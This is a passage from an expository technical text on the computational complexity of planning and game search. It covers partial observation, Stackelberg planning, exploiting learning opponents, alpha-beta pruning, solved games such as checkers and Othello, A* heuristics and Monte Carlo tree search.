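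An agent that observes part of the state can base its next action on what it sees, so it again needs a strategy. This adds alternation to exponential memory and makes the problem complete for 2-EXPTIME, in which running times grow like 2^(2^n). Hidden information also affects problems with explicit lists. Pla and colleagues note that planning with partial observation and random results is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited and undecidable when it is unlimited.

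The undecidability comes from the probabilities. Rintanen reports that no algorithm can decide whether any plan made without observation reaches the goal with at least, say, 70% probability. Longer plans may keep raising the probability, and in general there is no length at which a search can safely stop. If the plan must succeed with certainty, the problem is decidable because only the set of possible states matters.

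Teams can face hidden information even when each member sees a lot. In Demaine and colleagues' team games, each robot has its own player, who sees only the passages that robot can reach. A player must make the same move in all situations that look the same to them, so a search can't treat each position separately. The team can still prove that it has a winning strategy by writing it out as a table, but the table may be exponentially long. The hard games of polynomial length are complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. When the robots can undo their changes, the hard games are undecidable.

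More information can also make planning harder. Pla and colleagues studied Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities and earns a known reward. A planner given a list of the states can find the best long-run strategy in polynomial time. They then let the agent see, before each move, exactly where every sequence of ℓ actions would lead, much as a driver might with live traffic data.

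With one-step forecasts (ℓ = 1), the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but for every fixed ℓ of 2 or more it is NP-hard. A strategy must specify an action for every possible forecast, and with 10 states and 3 actions there can be 1,000 one-step forecasts from each state and 10^12 two-step forecasts. The number of one-step forecasts already grows exponentially with the number of actions, but the polynomial-time method avoids listing them, so the number of forecasts alone doesn't explain why the problem becomes NP-hard at ℓ = 2. The hardness lies in using the forecasts optimally, since an agent can still ignore them and solve the original problem quickly.

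### Announcing the length of the game

*Hardness of Chosen Length Planning Games and Regular Fixed Methods FOND HTN* (Dekker and Behnke, 2025) introduced a game in which the planner must announce in advance how many moves the game will last. The two sides take turns applying actions, and the planner wins only if the goal is true after exactly that many moves. In one example, a truck driver promises to arrive at time 4, because there is nowhere to park and the customer will be waiting. If a traffic light is red, she waits and then takes the direct road, but if it is green, she drives on and takes a detour to use up the time.

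Deciding whether the planner can announce in advance the exact number of moves in which it will win is EXPSPACE-complete, even when the planner sees everything. In an ordinary game, once the backward algorithm marks a position, the position stays marked, so the algorithm stops after at most exponentially many passes. In the announced-length game, a planner that can win in exactly 10 moves may be unable to win in exactly 12. Dekker and Behnke show how to add a counter to the rules that lets the planner win only when the number of moves is divisible by a chosen number.

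Their algorithm therefore computes a new set of winning positions for each length. The set takes exponential memory to store and can change doubly exponentially many times before it repeats. They also describe a version of chess in which White announces the number of moves and must give checkmate on the last one, and they conjecture that its generalized version is EXPSPACE-complete.

### Opponents that do not choose the worst reply

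All the results for adversarial play so far assume that the opponent can make any legal move. Whether a less capable opponent makes planning easier depends on how its moves are generated.

In Papadimitriou (1985), *Games against nature*, the opponent tosses fair coins, and the question is whether the planner can win with probability at least 1/2. Suppose a coin determines y in the three-variable formula from the previous section. Setting x to true still wins every time. Setting x to false, which loses against a perfect opponent, now wins half the time, because the planner can win if y comes up true.

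Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes Papadimitriou's main result, that games against a random opponent are PSPACE-complete if they last polynomially many moves. The usual depth-first search solves them in polynomial memory if it averages over the opponent's possible replies instead of taking the worst one. The problem is hard because random play produces every sequence of replies with positive probability, so a planner that wins with probability 1 must beat every sequence, as it would have to against a perfect opponent.

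Adding one coin toss before the game, where tails is an immediate loss, turns this into a question about 1/2. If the planner wins the original game with probability p, it wins the new one with probability p/2, which reaches 1/2 only if p = 1. A fast algorithm for games against chance would therefore also solve games against a perfect opponent. Littman and colleagues note that planning against chance is EXPTIME-complete when the number of moves is unlimited.

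Chance also makes a plan harder to evaluate. In an example from Littman and colleagues, an attempt to build a sandcastle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and digging a moat works half the time. Digging once and then building succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. It is better to make two attempts to build without a moat, which succeed with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. A plan with 100 random steps can have 2^100 possible histories. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given plan reaches a required probability of success is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. PP is a class of problems about whether a majority of possible outcomes are successes.

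### An opponent that moves last

In Stackelberg planning, a leader carries out its whole plan before a follower makes its own. For example, a company secures its network before an attacker looks for a way in. The leader tries to make the follower's goal impossible or as costly as possible to reach. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* that this problem is PSPACE-complete when plans can have any length. That puts it in the same class as planning without an opponent, and below EXPTIME, the class for games in which the sides keep alternating.

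Polynomial memory is enough because a program can go through the states the leader could reach and check whether the follower has a plan from each one. Checking that no plan exists takes about as much memory as checking that one does, since the program only has to reverse its answer.

An opponent makes more difference when both plans must be short. The problem is then to decide whether the leader has a short plan that makes every short follower plan fail, which takes one ∃ followed by one ∀. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas deciding whether a short plan exists without an opponent is NP-complete. For example, a defender who can close 20 of 40 entrances has about 138 billion choices, and testing each one requires solving the attacker's planning problem.

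Some easy planning problems also become hard when a follower is present. Behnke and Steinmetz proved that deciding whether a leader can block the follower is NP-complete even under the restrictions that make block stacking easy for a lone agent.

### Opponents that run a known algorithm

If the opponent is a known deterministic program that runs in polynomial time, finding a winning plan of polynomial length is in NP, because the planner can check a plan by simulating the opponent's replies. It is also NP-hard, because the problem becomes classical planning when the opponent always passes.

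A learning algorithm is harder to exploit, because its later moves depend on how the agent plays now. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025), an agent plays the same game T times against a learner. The agent knows both players' rewards and the learner's algorithm, multiplicative weights. This algorithm chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ηR), where R is the total reward the action would have earned so far and η sets the speed of learning.

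In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, suppose the agent plays rock 20 times. Paper would have earned the learner 20 points, rock 0 and scissors −20, so the learner now plays paper with about 87% probability. The agent can then profit by playing scissors until the learner adapts. In a larger game, the agent has to decide which of the learner's habits to encourage, in what order, and how much reward to give up to do it.

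Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence of moves in a T-round game whose total reward is within cT of the best possible, for some constant c > 0. The loss per round therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer. Their proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2 and the agent's moves represent roads between cities. The learner's accumulated totals can take a vast number of combinations, and each move changes them. The difficulty doesn't come from describing the game compactly, because the reward tables are written out in full and the algorithm may take time polynomial in T.

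This hardness result concerns games in which the two sides' interests can partly coincide, not strictly adversarial (zero-sum) games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends it to many other learning algorithms and to agents that randomize their moves, but also shows that zero-sum games are easy. In each round, the agent works out the learner's current probabilities and plays the best reply. This earns at least the value of the game, which is the average reward the agent could guarantee against any opponent.

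No other sequence can do much better than the simple method's if the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average reward approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. If the learner's total regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, the simple method loses at most 0.01 per round compared with the best sequence. A known learner with opposed interests is therefore much easier to plan against than a perfect opponent, at least if the planner accepts a small loss.

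### What the classes prove

The table assumes succinct descriptions unless it says otherwise. "Short" means polynomial in the length of the description.

| Setting | Complexity | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list of states, everything visible, no step limit in the input | Polynomial time | Mark winning positions backwards | Rintanen |
| No opponent, short plan | NP-complete | The plan is a short proof | Behnke and Steinmetz |
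| No opponent, plan of any length | PSPACE-complete | Plans can be exponentially long | Bylander |
| Worst-case opponent, short game | PSPACE-complete | Choices alternate for polynomially many moves | Feigenbaum |
| Chance, short game | PSPACE-complete | Random play covers every reply | Papadimitriou |
| Nondeterministic results, play of any length | EXPTIME-complete | Choices alternate in polynomial memory | Rintanen |
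| No observation, success certain | EXPSPACE-complete | The planner tracks sets of states | Rintanen |
| Partial observation, success certain | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Sets of states plus alternation | Rintanen |
| Teams with private information, short game | NEXPTIME-complete for hard puzzles | The strategy is an exponentially long proof | Demaine and colleagues |
| Teams with private information, play of any length | Undecidable for hard puzzles | Private information with unlimited play | Demaine and colleagues |
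| Opponent, length announced in advance | EXPSPACE-complete | Winning positions change with the length | Dekker and Behnke |
| Opponent replies once, plans of any length | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory can rule out a reply | Behnke and Steinmetz |
| Opponent replies once, short plans | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | One ∃ followed by one ∀ | Behnke and Steinmetz |
| Known learner, interests not strictly opposed, explicit rewards | NP-hard to get within cT | Each move changes later behaviour | Assos and colleagues |
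| Forecasts of two or more steps, explicit states | NP-hard | The strategy depends on the forecast | Pla and colleagues |

The problems in the EXPTIME, NEXPTIME, EXPSPACE, 2-EXPTIME and undecidable rows provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problem in EXPTIME takes roughly 2^n steps. If a reduction turns that problem's inputs of length n into planning problems of length n², the planning problems must take roughly 2^√m steps in the worst case, where m is their length. Other reductions change the exponent, but the bound still outgrows every polynomial. The same bound applies to NEXPTIME, EXPSPACE and 2-EXPTIME, because they contain EXPTIME. For 2-EXPTIME, a similar argument gives a doubly exponential bound.

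The results in the PSPACE rows rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P differs from PSPACE, and those in the NP, Σ₂ᵖ, learner and forecast rows do so only if P differs from NP. Proving either conjecture would not show that these problems take exponential time.

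## Exact search with pruning and heuristics

Plain depth-first search solves any game of polynomial length, but it examines every ending. Most game programs examine far fewer endings and still give the exact answer, because they can often show that a move is bad before looking at every reply to it.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Suppose the planner has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the game then ends with a score. The planner wants a high score and the opponent wants a low one.

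| Planner's move | Scores after the three replies | Score after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 18, 20 | 15 |
| B | 10, 17, 19 | 10 |
| C | 12, 14, 16 | 12 |

A program that works through the rows from left to right first finds that A guarantees 15. The first reply to B leads to a score of 10, so B is worth at most 10, whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program can drop it. It drops C after one ending for the same reason. It has then examined 5 of the 9 endings and shown that A is the best move. The exact values of B and C remain unknown, but they don't affect the choice.

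In longer games, the program carries two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the score the planner can already guarantee by playing differently earlier, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold the planner to. Once the search shows that a position's value is at most alpha or at least beta, one of the players has no reason to enter it, so the program stops examining it. *α-β Pruning* (Hsu, 2012) contrasts exact methods like this, which come with a proof that the skipped branches can't matter, with methods that cut a branch because it looks hopeless.

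There is a limit to how much any exact method can skip. To prove that the game above is worth 15, a program needs a strategy that earns the planner at least 15 and a strategy that holds it to at most 15. The planner's strategy fixes one move at each of its own turns but must cover every reply. With b moves per turn, d turns and the planner moving first, it leads to b^⌊d/2⌋ endings, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The opponent's strategy leads to b^⌈d/2⌉ endings, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The two strategies have exactly one ending in common, the one that results when both sides follow them. The minimum is therefore

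b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches this minimum if it always tries the best move first. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961, and *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (Knuth and Moore, 1975) is the standard analysis. The formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 endings for the small tree. For the ten-move example game with scores at the end, it gives 2,047 endings instead of 1,048,576. If the endings are only wins and losses, 1,024 endings are enough, because a winning strategy for one side proves the result.

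Pruning roughly halves the exponent, so a program can look about twice as far ahead with the same work. The work still grows exponentially with depth. If each side in the example game moved 20 times instead of 5, the program would have to examine about 2.2 trillion endings even in the best case.

### The order of moves

The program examined only 5 endings in the small tree because it looked at the best move first, and at the strongest reply to each move first. If it takes the rows in the order B, C, A and reads each from right to left, it can never stop early and examines all nine. According to lecture slides by Sturtevant (2013), the search examines about b^d positions with the worst ordering, b^(3d/4) with an average one and b^(d/2) with a perfect one. For the ten-move game, these are about a million, 33,000 and 1,000 positions.

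A perfect ordering would require already knowing the best moves, which the search is meant to find, so programs have to guess. A poor guess slows the search without changing its answer. The course notes *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* recommend sorting moves by a quick evaluation of the positions they lead to, and describe the usual performance as reasonably close to the best case. Many programs also search a few moves deep first, then use the results to order a deeper search. The shallow searches add little to the total time because each is much smaller than the next. A trained network can also suggest an order.

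### Trading memory for time

Players can often reach the same position by different orders of moves, which game programmers call a transposition. Two players who take turns placing their own stones on a board of ten squares can fill it in 3,628,800 orders, but only 17,303 different positions can arise. Plain depth-first search searches a position again each time it reaches it by a different order. A program with a transposition table stores an exact value or a bound, such as "at most 10", for each position it has searched and looks it up when the position comes back.

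Depth-first search alone needs memory for little more than the current line of play, but a complete transposition table can grow as large as the set of positions. Programs usually give the table a fixed size and overwrite old entries when it fills up, so they repeat some of the work.

The same trade-off between time and memory exists without an opponent. Bäckström and Jonsson's *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* studies problems in which actions only make conditions true and never require one to be false. Depth-first search finds a shortest plan for these problems in polynomial memory, but the paper's bound on its running time grows like v!, where v is the number of conditions. With 20 conditions, a search that stores states has about a million to store, while 20! is about 2.4 × 10^18.

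Proof-number search uses memory to decide where to look next. Suppose one of the planner's moves leaves the opponent two legal replies and another leaves thirty. The program must show that two positions are won to prove that the first move wins, and thirty to prove that the second does. These counts are the moves' proof numbers, and the program starts with the move that has the smaller one. A position where the planner moves gets the smallest proof number among its successors, since one winning move is enough. A position where the opponent moves gets the sum, since the planner must have an answer to every reply. A second set of numbers, with the roles reversed, measures how far the program is from proving that the planner can't win.

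This works best when forcing moves, such as a series of checks in chess, leave the opponent few options. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, notes that researchers developed a depth-first version for puzzles with very long solutions.

Programmers build endgame databases by applying the backward-marking method from the previous section to the last part of a game. Chess databases hold the exact results of positions with up to seven pieces. When a program searching forwards reaches a position in the database, it can stop and look up the result of perfect play from there.

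### Solved games

Game researchers distinguish several levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play from the starting position, possibly without giving a strategy. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result against any opponent. A strong solution gives the best play from every position reachable by legal moves, including those that arise only after mistakes by both sides.

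In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that it had weakly solved checkers, showing that the game is a draw with perfect play. My Modern Met's *Here’s What a Perfect Game of Checkers Looks Like, According to Researchers* dates the start of the work to 1989. The team built databases of about 39 trillion endgame positions and searched forwards from the start of the game until it reached positions in the databases. Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* puts the number of checkers positions at 500 billion billion, so the databases held about one position in 13 million.

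Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games. In October 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced that he had weakly solved it and that it too is a draw. He began with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, counting mirror images once, and had a strong Othello program called Edax evaluate each for ten seconds. He then chose 2,587 of these positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw.

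Checking the predictions meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which required Edax to examine about 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single 3 GHz processor core roughly 1,300 years. Much of the effort went into positions where one side already looked clearly ahead. A player would normally ignore these positions, but the proof must cover them because the estimate could be wrong.

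The total is still tiny compared with the size of the game. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning on a tree with 10^58 lines of play would examine about 10^29 endings if every line counted separately. Transpositions probably explain much of the difference between that figure and the total.

The Othello result has had some outside scrutiny, but far less than a full check. In Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023), Fortnow accepted the result but cautioned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified it. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, started by the user ernest (2023), one participant asked whether Takizawa had switched off all the shortcuts that could make Edax miss something. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the program already turns off its unsafe pruning when it solves a position. He read Takizawa's changes and approved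 them. On 37 test positions, the original and modified versions did almost the same amount of work.

Delorme approved the change to the code, not the 1.5 billion results. Takizawa published his programs and raw output so that others could recompute any part of the proof, but apparently no one has published an independent recomputation. The draw is probably correct, since expert players had long expected it and the method is standard, but it is not yet as well established as the checkers result.

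A weak solution also does not guarantee perfect play. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) therefore proposes an intermediate level of solution, which gives the best move after any mistakes by one side, provided that the other side has made none. With perfect move ordering, this takes at most about d times as much computation as alpha-beta pruning. Takizawa computed such a solution for Othello on a 6-by-6 board, whereas an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after 4 trillion. For Connect Four, the set of positions to certify was more than 9,000 times smaller than in a strong solution.

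The number of positions is only a rough guide to how hard a game is to solve. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) shows that perfect play in chess on a 5-by-5 board again leads to a draw. The search space is about as large as that of checkers, but the proof is short enough for a person to check, and most of the work was done on ordinary laptops. Pawns promote quickly on such a small board, which leads to rapid checkmates and lets the program prune whole branches.

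### Who wins at Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so there are no draws. The first player can always force a win, which can be proved without search.

Suppose the second player in Hex had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then ignore it and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for the cell with the extra stone, the first player could place another stone anywhere instead. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so the first player would win. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

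Takizawa gives Hex as an example of an ultra-weak solution, because the argument proves that at least one first move wins but doesn't show which of the 121 on an 11-by-11 board it is. The first player can't find a winning move by testing the position after each first move, as in the ten-move example game, because the argument applies only to the empty board.

Deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete in the generalization of Hex that Even and Tarjan studied. Their theorem doesn't imply that a winning first move on an empty board is hard to find, but nobody knows a fast method that works on every board size.

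### Heuristics that never overestimate

A planner without an opponent can skip states by estimating how far they are from the goal. Such an estimate is called a heuristic, and it is admissible if it never exceeds the true distance. Suppose a planner has already found a plan of 10 actions. It then reaches a state by another path after 6 actions, and the admissible estimate of the remaining distance is 5. Any plan that continues this path has at least 11 actions, so the planner can abandon the path without missing a shorter plan. In a game, the planner can similarly use an upper bound on its final score, pruning a branch if the bound is no higher than alpha.

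The standard algorithm of this kind is A* (pronounced "A star"). It always continues from the state where the number of actions taken so far plus the estimated number remaining is lowest. If the heuristic is admissible, the first plan it completes is a shortest one. With a perfect heuristic and sensible handling of ties, it can go straight to the goal.

*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) showed that even an almost perfect heuristic often gives A* little help. It considered a heuristic whose estimate is always exactly c actions too low (or zero, where that would make it negative). Before A* can rule out a shorter plan, it must examine every state for which the number of actions needed to reach it, plus the heuristic's estimate of the number remaining, is below the length of the shortest plan. If c = 1, that includes every state on every shortest plan, except the goal states.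 If c is larger, it also includes states on plans up to c − 1 actions longer than the shortest. The heuristic therefore gives little help when a problem has a great many shortest or nearly shortest plans.

In the Gripper domain, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. The robot can take the balls in any order, so almost any division of the balls between the rooms can occur in a shortest or nearly shortest plan. In the Miconic domain, a lift collects passengers, and in the blocks domain, a robot arm rearranges towers. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas.

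| Task | Error of the heuristic | States that A* must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Carry 10 balls to the next room | 1 | 34,301 of 68,608 |
| Carry 10 balls to the next room | 3 | 68,586 of 68,608 |
| Bring 10 passengers from different floors to the ground floor | 4 | 638,286 of 649,539 |
| Move the top block of a 15-block tower to the bottom | 1 | 103,071,652 |

In all three domains the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the task. Helmert and Röger say that similar theorems hold for several other standard domains, including Logistics, in which vehicles deliver packages. Heuristics this accurate probably cannot be computed in polynomial time for the benchmark domains in which finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, because a polynomial-time heuristic with a constant error would imply that P = NP.

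In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that the work of A* grows only in proportion to the length of the plan when the heuristic's error is constant. His proof assumed a fixed branching factor, a single goal state and no transpositions, but all the common planning benchmarks have transpositions.

The difficulty comes more from this style of search than from the task. Gripper is trivial for a person, who would carry any two balls at a time. A planner that treats the balls as interchangeable needs to record only the robot's location, the number of balls in each room and the number in its arms. With 10 balls, this reduces the number of states from 68,608 to 60. The theorems don't apply to planners that exploit symmetry in this way, or to those that translate planning into logical formulas. Helmert and Röger concluded that refining the heuristic beyond a certain point is "basically fruitless", and recommended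 improving other parts of the search.

### Why many planning benchmarks are easy

Planners that accept any valid plan, not only the shortest, solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds. Two of the best optimal planners of the time solved at most 8. The general planning problem is PSPACE-complete whether or not the plan has to be shortest, so its complexity class does not reflect this difference.

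Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, point out that most planning benchmarks are NP-complete or even solvable in polynomial time. Their notation can express PSPACE-complete problems, but the benchmarks use only a small part of what it can express. For example, the notation can describe a problem that requires counting through every binary number of a given length, but delivering packages by truck doesn't require this.

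PSPACE-completeness is also too coarse a category to show why a planning problem is hard. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if checking the effect of a single action is PSPACE-complete. The category therefore includes both problems with simple actions but enormously long plans and problems with short plans in which each action takes great effort to work out.

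To separate these cases, they changed how the input encodes the maximum plan length. A limit of a million actions normally takes 20 binary digits, but they write it as a row of a million marks, so the input is at least as long as any plan it allows. A problem is then no longer hard just because its plan is long. For example, with the fifty switches from the previous section, the agent never has a choice of actions, so a program can find the plan in time polynomial in the length of this longer input.

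Under this measure, planning is NP-complete if a program can check each action in polynomial time, and it belongs to a harder class if the actions are harder to check. The method separates the difficulty of finding a plan from the time needed to carry it out, but it doesn't make any planner faster.

A PSPACE-complete problem also doesn't have to take longer than an NP-complete one. Bäckström and Jonsson cite two restricted planning problems, one from each class, with essentially the same bounds on running time. They showed that many restricted types of planning are either solvable in polynomial time or require time that grows like 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0. The lower bounds in both results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they would lose their support if OpenAI's claimed refutation of the hypothesis is correct.

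Another way to judge a task's difficulty is by how simple a heuristic can be and still lead a planner to the goal without backtracking. *An Empirical Study of Perfect Potential Heuristics* (Corrêa and Pommerening, 2019) describes an earlier study that used this measure for heuristics that add up weights for features of a state, such as whether a certain ball is in the right room. A task that needs only simple features is easy in practice, however large its state space. The earlier results don't carry over directly to finding shortest plans, so Corrêa and Pommerening investigated how complex such heuristics must be for that purpose. In Gripper, for example, a robot that keeps moving balls to the right room will finish, but to prove that its plan is the shortest, a planner has to rule out every shorter one.

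## Approximate planning and the guarantees it gives up

Even with perfect pruning, an exact search of a long game takes exponential time, so most programs stop before the end and estimate who is ahead. In the ten-move example game, a search that stops after four plies (a ply is one move by one side) reaches 4^4 = 256 positions instead of 1,048,576 endings. An evaluation function gives each of these positions a score, such as an estimated probability that the planner wins. Minimax then passes the scores back up the tree as if they were the results of finished games.

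The planner makes the move with the best score, waits for the reply and searches again. On its first three turns it relies on estimates. By its fourth turn only four moves remain, so the search reaches the end of the game and is exact. Over the whole game it evaluates 4 × 256 + 16 = 1,040 positions. But if one of its first three moves loses a winning position, the later exact searches can't recover the win unless the opponent also makes a mistake.

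### How evaluation errors affect the choice of move

Suppose every estimate is within ε of the position's true value, which is the result of perfect play from there. Taking the largest or smallest of several numbers never increases the largest error, so each move's score at the top of the tree is also within ε of its true value. At worst, a bad move's score is ε too high and the best move's score is ε too low, so the move the planner chooses is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. In the example game, the three approximate choices lose at most 6ε in total.

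This guarantee is almost useless in a game that can only be won or lost, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. If ε is below 1/2, the evaluation function separates won positions from lost ones, so the planner can find a winning move from any won position by looking one move ahead. If ε is 1/2 or more, the planner can turn a win into a loss and still satisfy the bound. When deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, no polynomial-time evaluation function can keep ε below 1/2 in every position unless P = PSPACE.

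Looking further ahead improves the guarantee if later rewards count for less. In a discounted problem, a reward t moves from now counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. A planner that looks H moves ahead adds up the discounted rewards on the way and uses the evaluation function for everything after that. Discounting shrinks the evaluation error by a factor of γ^H, so each choice costs at most 2γ^H ε. The planner makes such a choice on every move, and later losses are discounted too, so the total loss is at most

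2γ^H ε (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ).

Suppose each move earns between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1. The most any planner can earn is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Moves of look-ahead (H) | Largest possible loss according to the bound |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

The bound in the first row guarantees nothing, since nobody can lose more than 10. Halving the bound takes about 6.6 more moves of look-ahead, which multiplies the work of a full search by about 9,000 when there are four choices per move.

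The bound assumes that the planner's model is correct, that its search over the H moves is exact, and that the evaluation function is within ε of the true value in every state. The same formula holds against an opponent, provided that the search considers every reply. It fails for ordinary board games, where the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, because then γ = 1 and the formula divides by zero. ε is also hard to know for a real program, because it is the largest error in any state, and testing a sample of positions mainly measures the average error.

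### Sparse sampling

When actions have random results, a single action may lead to billions of states, so even a short search can be impossible to complete. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) replaced the full list of results with a sample. Its algorithm needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. The algorithm simulates each of the k available actions C times, does the same from every state it reaches, and stops after H moves. Working backwards, it averages the C results for each action and picks the action with the highest average.

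This takes about (kC)^H simulations. That number doesn't depend on how many states there are, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If results lie between 0 and 1, the average of 100 samples has at most a 4% chance of differing from the true average by more than 0.14, whether the action can lead to ten states or 10^20.

The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the horizon H. With 4 actions and 10 samples of each, looking 4 moves ahead takes about 2.6 million simulations, and looking 10 moves ahead takes about 10^16. Kearns and colleagues proved that a planner with only a simulator can't avoid exponential growth in general. If only one of 2^H sequences of actions ends in a reward, and nothing along the way indicates which, the planner has to try a large share of them.

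Sampling works for chance events because rare results have little effect on an average, but an opponent can choose the rare result every time. If one of 100 legal replies refutes a move, a random sample of 10 replies misses it 90% of the time. To give a worst-case guarantee, a planner must therefore consider all 100.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best so far. It begins with a tree that contains only the current position and repeats four steps:

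1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest selection score at each point until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the position's value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a trained network.
4. Backup: it adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path, with the sign or scale reversed for the opponent's moves.

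When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. The number of simulations, or "visits", measures how much it has searched.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, from *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006). A move's selection score is its average result plus c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c = 0.5 and N = 100. Move A has averaged 0.60 over 80 tries, so its score is 0.72. Move B has averaged only 0.50 over 20 tries, but its score is 0.74, so the program tries B next. If that simulation ends in a loss, B's score drops to 0.71 and the program returns to A.

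Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move approaches zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical number of simulations is enough.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a network both to evaluate positions and to suggest moves. Its search scores each move by adding roughly cP√N/(1 + n) to the move's average result, where P is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the move has been tried. This lets the search skip most legal moves, but makes it depend on the network's accuracy. With c = 1, an untried move with P = 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.064 after 4,096 visits to the position. After ten million visits the bonus is 3.2, enough to outweigh any difference in average results on a scale from 0 to 1.

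### When search misleads

UCT can take extremely long to converge. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) analyses a tree that works like a game in which the planner has ten chances to stop. Stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.9, at the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth, but refusing all ten gives 1. UCT soon finds the 0.9, while its first attempts at continuing mostly yield 0.8 or less. It therefore continues past the first chance in only about ln N of N simulations, ignoring constant factors. It continues past the second in about the logarithm of that number, and so on for each later chance.

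The number of simulations needed to find the reward of 1 can thus grow like a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^…)), whose height increases with the depth of the tree. A depth-first search of the ten-chance game would look at eleven endings. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a version of UCT with a larger exploration bonus. Its total loss over n simulations is at most on the order of 2^D √n in a tree of depth D. This bound is still exponential in the depth, but it grows far more slowly than a tower of exponentials.

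Chess has a less extreme version of this problem. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) found that "search traps", positions in which a plausible-looking move lets the opponent force a quick win, were common even in grandmaster games. UCT often missed traps that a full minimax search of a few moves would find.

Averaging partly explains this. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one of which wins at once, and the planner wins 60% of simulations after each of the others. After the planner has tried every reply equally often, its average win rate is still 58%. It will eventually concentrate on the winning reply, but it may have to find several such replies in a row, each hidden among other moves. A good network can reduce the problem by directing the search to the dangerous replies early. Leela Chess Zero, which combines a network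 with Monte Carlo tree search, won a major computer chess cup in 2023.

Deeper minimax search can also make decisions worse. Suppose an evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions, independently. If the planner is winning after each of the opponent's four possible replies, a search one ply deeper finds the win only if the function judges all four resulting positions correctly, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Evaluating the original position directly would be right 90% of the time. If exactly one reply refutes the planner's play, the deeper search is better, because it wrongly reports a win with probability 0.1 × 0.9³ = 7%, compared with 10% for direct evaluation.

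*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) examined families of game trees in which searching deeper brings the choice of move closer to a random one. Real games usually don't have this problem. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, and the evaluation often becomes more reliable near the end of the game, so chess programs generally play better when they search deeper. But *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found positions where looking ahead does harm in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent.

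### Approximating the value of a game

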